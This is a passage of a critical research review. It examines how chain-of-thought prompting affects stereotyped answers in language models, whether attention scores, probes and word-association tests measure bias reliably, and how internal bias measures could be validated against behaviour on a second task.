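With chain-of-thought, all three models gave more stereotypical answers, but their attention scores shrank. Both can happen because each attention score is an average over questions with the same type of answer and does not depend on how many such questions there are. A drop in the scores therefore does not indicate less biased behaviour. Probe fidelity is also an unreliable guide to behaviour, since it fell in two of the models and rose slightly in the third.

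Pearman and colleagues also examined what the models wrote. Three of them labelled 257 chains of reasoning for seven behaviours, including logical correctness, biased statements and "dissociation", where the reasoning does not match the answer. They then trained a classifier for each label and applied it to the remaining 27,308 chains. Chains that led to biased answers were logically correct about as often as chains that led to "unknown". Several behaviours accompanied biased answers, including making explicitly biased statements, picking at random, inventing context and rejecting options on grammatical grounds.

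This is a helpful warning against assuming that every stereotypical answer comes from a stereotype, but some of the details are less reliable. Acknowledging a lack of information was the only behaviour linked to "unknown" answers, which follows almost directly from how the researchers defined that behaviour. The annotators agreed only moderately on invented context and grammatical objections, and the classifiers for those two labels missed the researchers' accuracy target. The researchers also used the classifiers to label Mistral's reasoning, although none of the 257 chains came from Mistral.

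A more serious problem is that the models could write no more than 200 tokens. One of the paper's examples of dissociation is a reasoning chain that stops before it reaches a conclusion, which may only have hit this limit. Reasoning models often need many more tokens. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini used up to 2,304 tokens to decide which of two categories a single word belonged to. QwQ may therefore have done poorly because its reasoning was cut off, though Pearman and colleagues attribute its results to "overthinking".

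### A superficial correction, or a measure of the answer?

Pearman and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought corrects behaviour superficially, leaving the key heads "only momentarily quiet rather than durably altered". They argue that the bias must still be there because, although these heads become balanced when a model abstains, probes can still read the answer type from the hidden states at most layers.

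No prompt could pass that test, because prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged and its attention heads will behave as before on the next prompt. The conclusion that the correction is superficial also fits the StereoSet results badly, because the Qwen models gave more stereotypical answers with chain-of-thought, which means their answers were not corrected at all.

Llama3-8B's behaviour on BBQ did improve, and its probe results changed too. At layers 13, 28 and 29, the probes' average recall across the three answer types fell from 0.98–1.00 to 0.77–0.83. The test set has more than 400 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. This is some evidence that the hidden states changed along with the answers, but it doesn't show that a stereotype weakened.

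A second interpretation is that attention scores and probes measure different things. An attention score covers a single head, while a probe's input combines the output of every earlier layer. If heads in layers 14 to 17 of Qwen2.5-7B add information about the answer, a probe at layer 20 can still detect it, even if no head in layer 20 attends to the stereotyped words. High fidelity in a low-attention layer would then be unsurprising. This would also explain the lower fidelity in the low-attention layer of Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ, which comes before the main clusters of heads. The right comparison is between fidelity just before and just after a cluster, which would show what the cluster contributes.

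A third possibility is that both techniques mostly detect the answer the model has already given, which was in the prompt when the researchers took the measurements. Suppose a model reasons carefully, finds no evidence either way and picks the woman or the man at random. It should have abstained, but it doesn't favour the stereotype. A probe could still identify its stereotypical answers, because the hidden state contains the choice and may also encode which choice fits the stereotype. In that case, high fidelity after chain-of-thought is weak evidence that bias remains.

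The second and third interpretations are compatible and together explain the results better than the first, but they lead to different predictions. If the techniques mainly detect the answer, they should work almost as well on questions without social content, and much less well on hidden states taken before the answer options appear. If a stereotype persists through the reasoning, a score taken before the options appear should predict which answer the model will favor.

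### Association tests for reasoning models

Other researchers have used word association tests, which look for implicit bias, to study reasoning. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes implicit bias from internal bias. "Implicit" describes how covertly a model expresses a bias, so the evidence can come entirely from the model's outputs.

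Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a test that gives a model a list of words, half about careers and half about family, and has it write a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" next to each. The score is the share of career words with a man's name plus the share of family words with a woman's name, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. These are the averages over fifteen stereotypes, three of them about gender:

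| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias of the OpenAI and Anthropic models and had no clear effect on the other two. The OpenAI comparison involves two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Llama had no reasoning mode, so Apsel and Jones used a chain-of-thought prompt instead. Its score did not change, while Llama3-8B improved on BBQ. This difference may be due to the test format, since the association test has no "unknown" option and a model cannot improve by abstaining.

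Apsel and Jones included a kind of control that Pearman and colleagues did not. They repeated the test with words such as "restore" and "cause", which are neutral in themselves but tend to appear in positive or negative contexts. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the models, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it may instead give more influence to values that developers taught the models. We cannot tell from outputs alone whether reasoning prevents a stereotype from arising or suppresses it afterwards, but a reliable internal measurement could show this.

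Lee and Lai's measure comes closer to the model's processing. They told models to sort names by a rule, either a stereotypical one ("always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family") or its reverse, and counted the reasoning tokens. Across all ten tests, o3-mini used 53 per cent more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. On the three gender tests, four of the five models used more tokens for the reversed rule, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer. Claude often recognised the test, mentioning its abbreviation, "IAT", in 16 per cent of its reasoning.

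The extra tokens suggest that a model can have an association even when it follows the rule correctly. They don't show that the association is harmful, because all five models also used more tokens when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones.

### Do internal measures predict behaviour?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) compared internal and behavioural bias across hundreds of trained models and settings and found no correlation that held generally, according to Abdullah X (2026) in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* points out that early work of this kind mostly used static word vectors, with tasks such as coreference resolution and toxic language detection, so it may not apply to current models.

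*Bias after Prompting* describes two later studies of models like BERT. Delobelle and colleagues (2022) also found no significant correlation, and argued that the choice of sentence templates and word lists affects the result. Orgad and colleagues (2022) reduced bias on a task and then measured what had changed inside the model. They suggested that a redesigned internal measure could indicate biased behaviour better than the standard one, which is based on word associations. In a third study, however, Jin and colleagues (2021) found that reducing bias inside a model could make it fairer on later tasks.

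*Bias after Prompting* found very close agreement between the gender bias models showed on plain text, measured from next-token probabilities, and the bias they showed on multiple-choice prompts. For each of 40 occupations in WinoBias, Sivakumar and colleagues measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the sentence had a male pronoun than when it had a female one. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model, and at least 0.97 when the prompts used chain-of-thought.

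But both measures are based on the model's output. The "intrinsic" one is computed from the model's probabilities, not from its hidden states or attention. The two measures also use the same sentences and formula, which makes them more likely to agree.

The correlation can also be high when the amount of bias has changed a lot. If the preferences for three occupations shrink from 40, −20 and −60 points to 10, −5 and −15, the correlation between the two sets is 1, even though the bias has fallen by three quarters. Llama 3 8B showed a similar change on sentences that grammar alone can resolve. Its average bias on these fell from 27.7 per cent to 5.6 per cent when the prompt included three worked examples, but stayed at 46 per cent on ambiguous sentences.

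Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced two tests in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. One is the word association test that Apsel and Jones later used, and the other measures subtle discrimination in decisions. Lee and Lai report that scores on the two tests were correlated.

Abdullah X found no such link in a study of social class. It asked eight models how likely people with various Chilean surnames, some associated with the elite and some common, were to have a high-status education. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated this 62 percentage points more likely for the elite surnames than for the common ones. The models then scored applicants with identical qualifications but different surnames for jobs, fellowships and other opportunities. For five of the eight models, including Gemini, the surname changed the scores by less than 0.1 standard deviations, a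 margin that Abdullah X had set in advance. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association between surname and education and its effect on decisions was 0.20.

Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95 per cent interval around 0.20 runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which includes strong relationships in both directions. The surnames also hardly affected any decisions, so there was little for the association to predict. The near-zero effects are therefore more informative than the correlation. They show that a strong association need not influence a decision when the model has explicit evidence, just as stereotypes have less opportunity to affect answers to BBQ's disambiguated questions. The surnames might have affected decisions more if the models had been given less evidence about each applicant.

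Of these recent studies, only *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) compares hidden states with behaviour. Fuentes and Mueller averaged the hidden states for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences written by a beginner to get a direction that represents expertise. They then added descriptions such as "I'm a woman" to 2,000 questions about 20 professions, measured how far the hidden state lay along this direction, and scored the reading level of the model's reply.

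Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the models have internal biases that behavioural tests miss. They contradict themselves on gender, describing the expertise score as responsive to gender in the text but reporting no significant differences between gender groups in the caption of the main results figure. The evidence is clearer for income, but reading level also differed in that comparison.

Their hiring experiment shows that a direction can change a model's decisions without reliably predicting them, so changing the direction is not enough to validate it. Adding the expertise direction to Gemma-2-2B's hidden states raised the share of candidates it would hire from 50 to 75 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 25 per cent. In Llama-3-8B, subtracting it lowered the share from 95 to 41 per cent. But in unedited runs of Llama-3-8B, the rejected candidates often had higher expertise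 scores than the accepted ones.

The size of an internal difference also matters. If adding 10 units of the expertise direction raises the reading level by two school grades, and the scores for women and men differ by 0.2 units, the expected difference in reading level is only 0.04 grades. With enough questions the internal difference would be statistically significant, but a behavioural test that found no difference would be missing only a small effect. Researchers who report a hidden bias could calculate the expected effect from their own steering results.

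### A stricter test

A convincing validation would use an internal measurement to predict the model's behaviour on a second task, one on the same subject that played no part in designing the measurement. Predicting the answer to the original multiple-choice question is too easy a test, because the model's output probabilities already determine that answer and no internal measurement could improve on them.

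For example, in the first task the model might read a short text and answer whether the nurse in it is a woman, a man or of unknown gender. In the second, it might write many short stories about a nurse while the researcher records the pronouns. The researcher would repeat both tasks for a hundred other jobs, then test whether attention scores or probes from the first task predict the pronouns in the stories.

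The baseline for comparison uses only the output probabilities from the first task. Let $b$ be the logarithm of the probability of the stereotypical answer divided by that of the anti-stereotypical one, and let $x$ be the internal score. The researcher fits two models of the chance that a story uses the stereotypical pronoun:

$$\text{baseline: } \operatorname{logit} p = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b \qquad\quad \text{full: } \operatorname{logit} p = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 b + \gamma_2 x$$

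The logit turns a probability into a number that can take any value. On new stories, the average gain from the internal score is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{full}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{baseline}}(y_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is the pronoun that the story actually used. If the baseline typically gives that pronoun a probability of 0.60 and the full model gives it 0.66, the gain is about 0.14 bits per story. If $G$ is zero or negative, the internal score has added nothing.

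The internal score must be measured before the model's answer, and preferably before the answer options appear. Otherwise it may only reflect the choice that $b$ already measures.

The researcher also has to test the method on language models that weren't used to develop it. Head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so the researcher should carry over the procedure for choosing heads, layers and probes. In each new model, the researcher would apply that procedure to a separate set of questions, rescale the scores to a common range, and use the fitted values of $\gamma$ unchanged. Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ should count as one model for this purpose, because they probably share most of their parameters.

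Predicting individual stories makes better use of a small number of models than correlating one score per model. A study that correlates one score per model would need about 29 models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. With predictions for each story, the researcher can calculate $G$ separately for every model. If the internal score were useless, the chance that $G$ would be positive in all eight of eight unrelated models would be at most about 1 in 256.

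Abdullah X's study fixed the prompts, models and analysis before collecting the main results, which prevents researchers from trying many heads and layers and reporting only the best. It also set in advance the smallest effect that would matter. With a similar threshold for $G$, researchers could show that an internal score adds too little to be useful, rather than just failing to find a benefit. Auditors could then rely on output probabilities, which some online services provide and which don't require access to hidden states.
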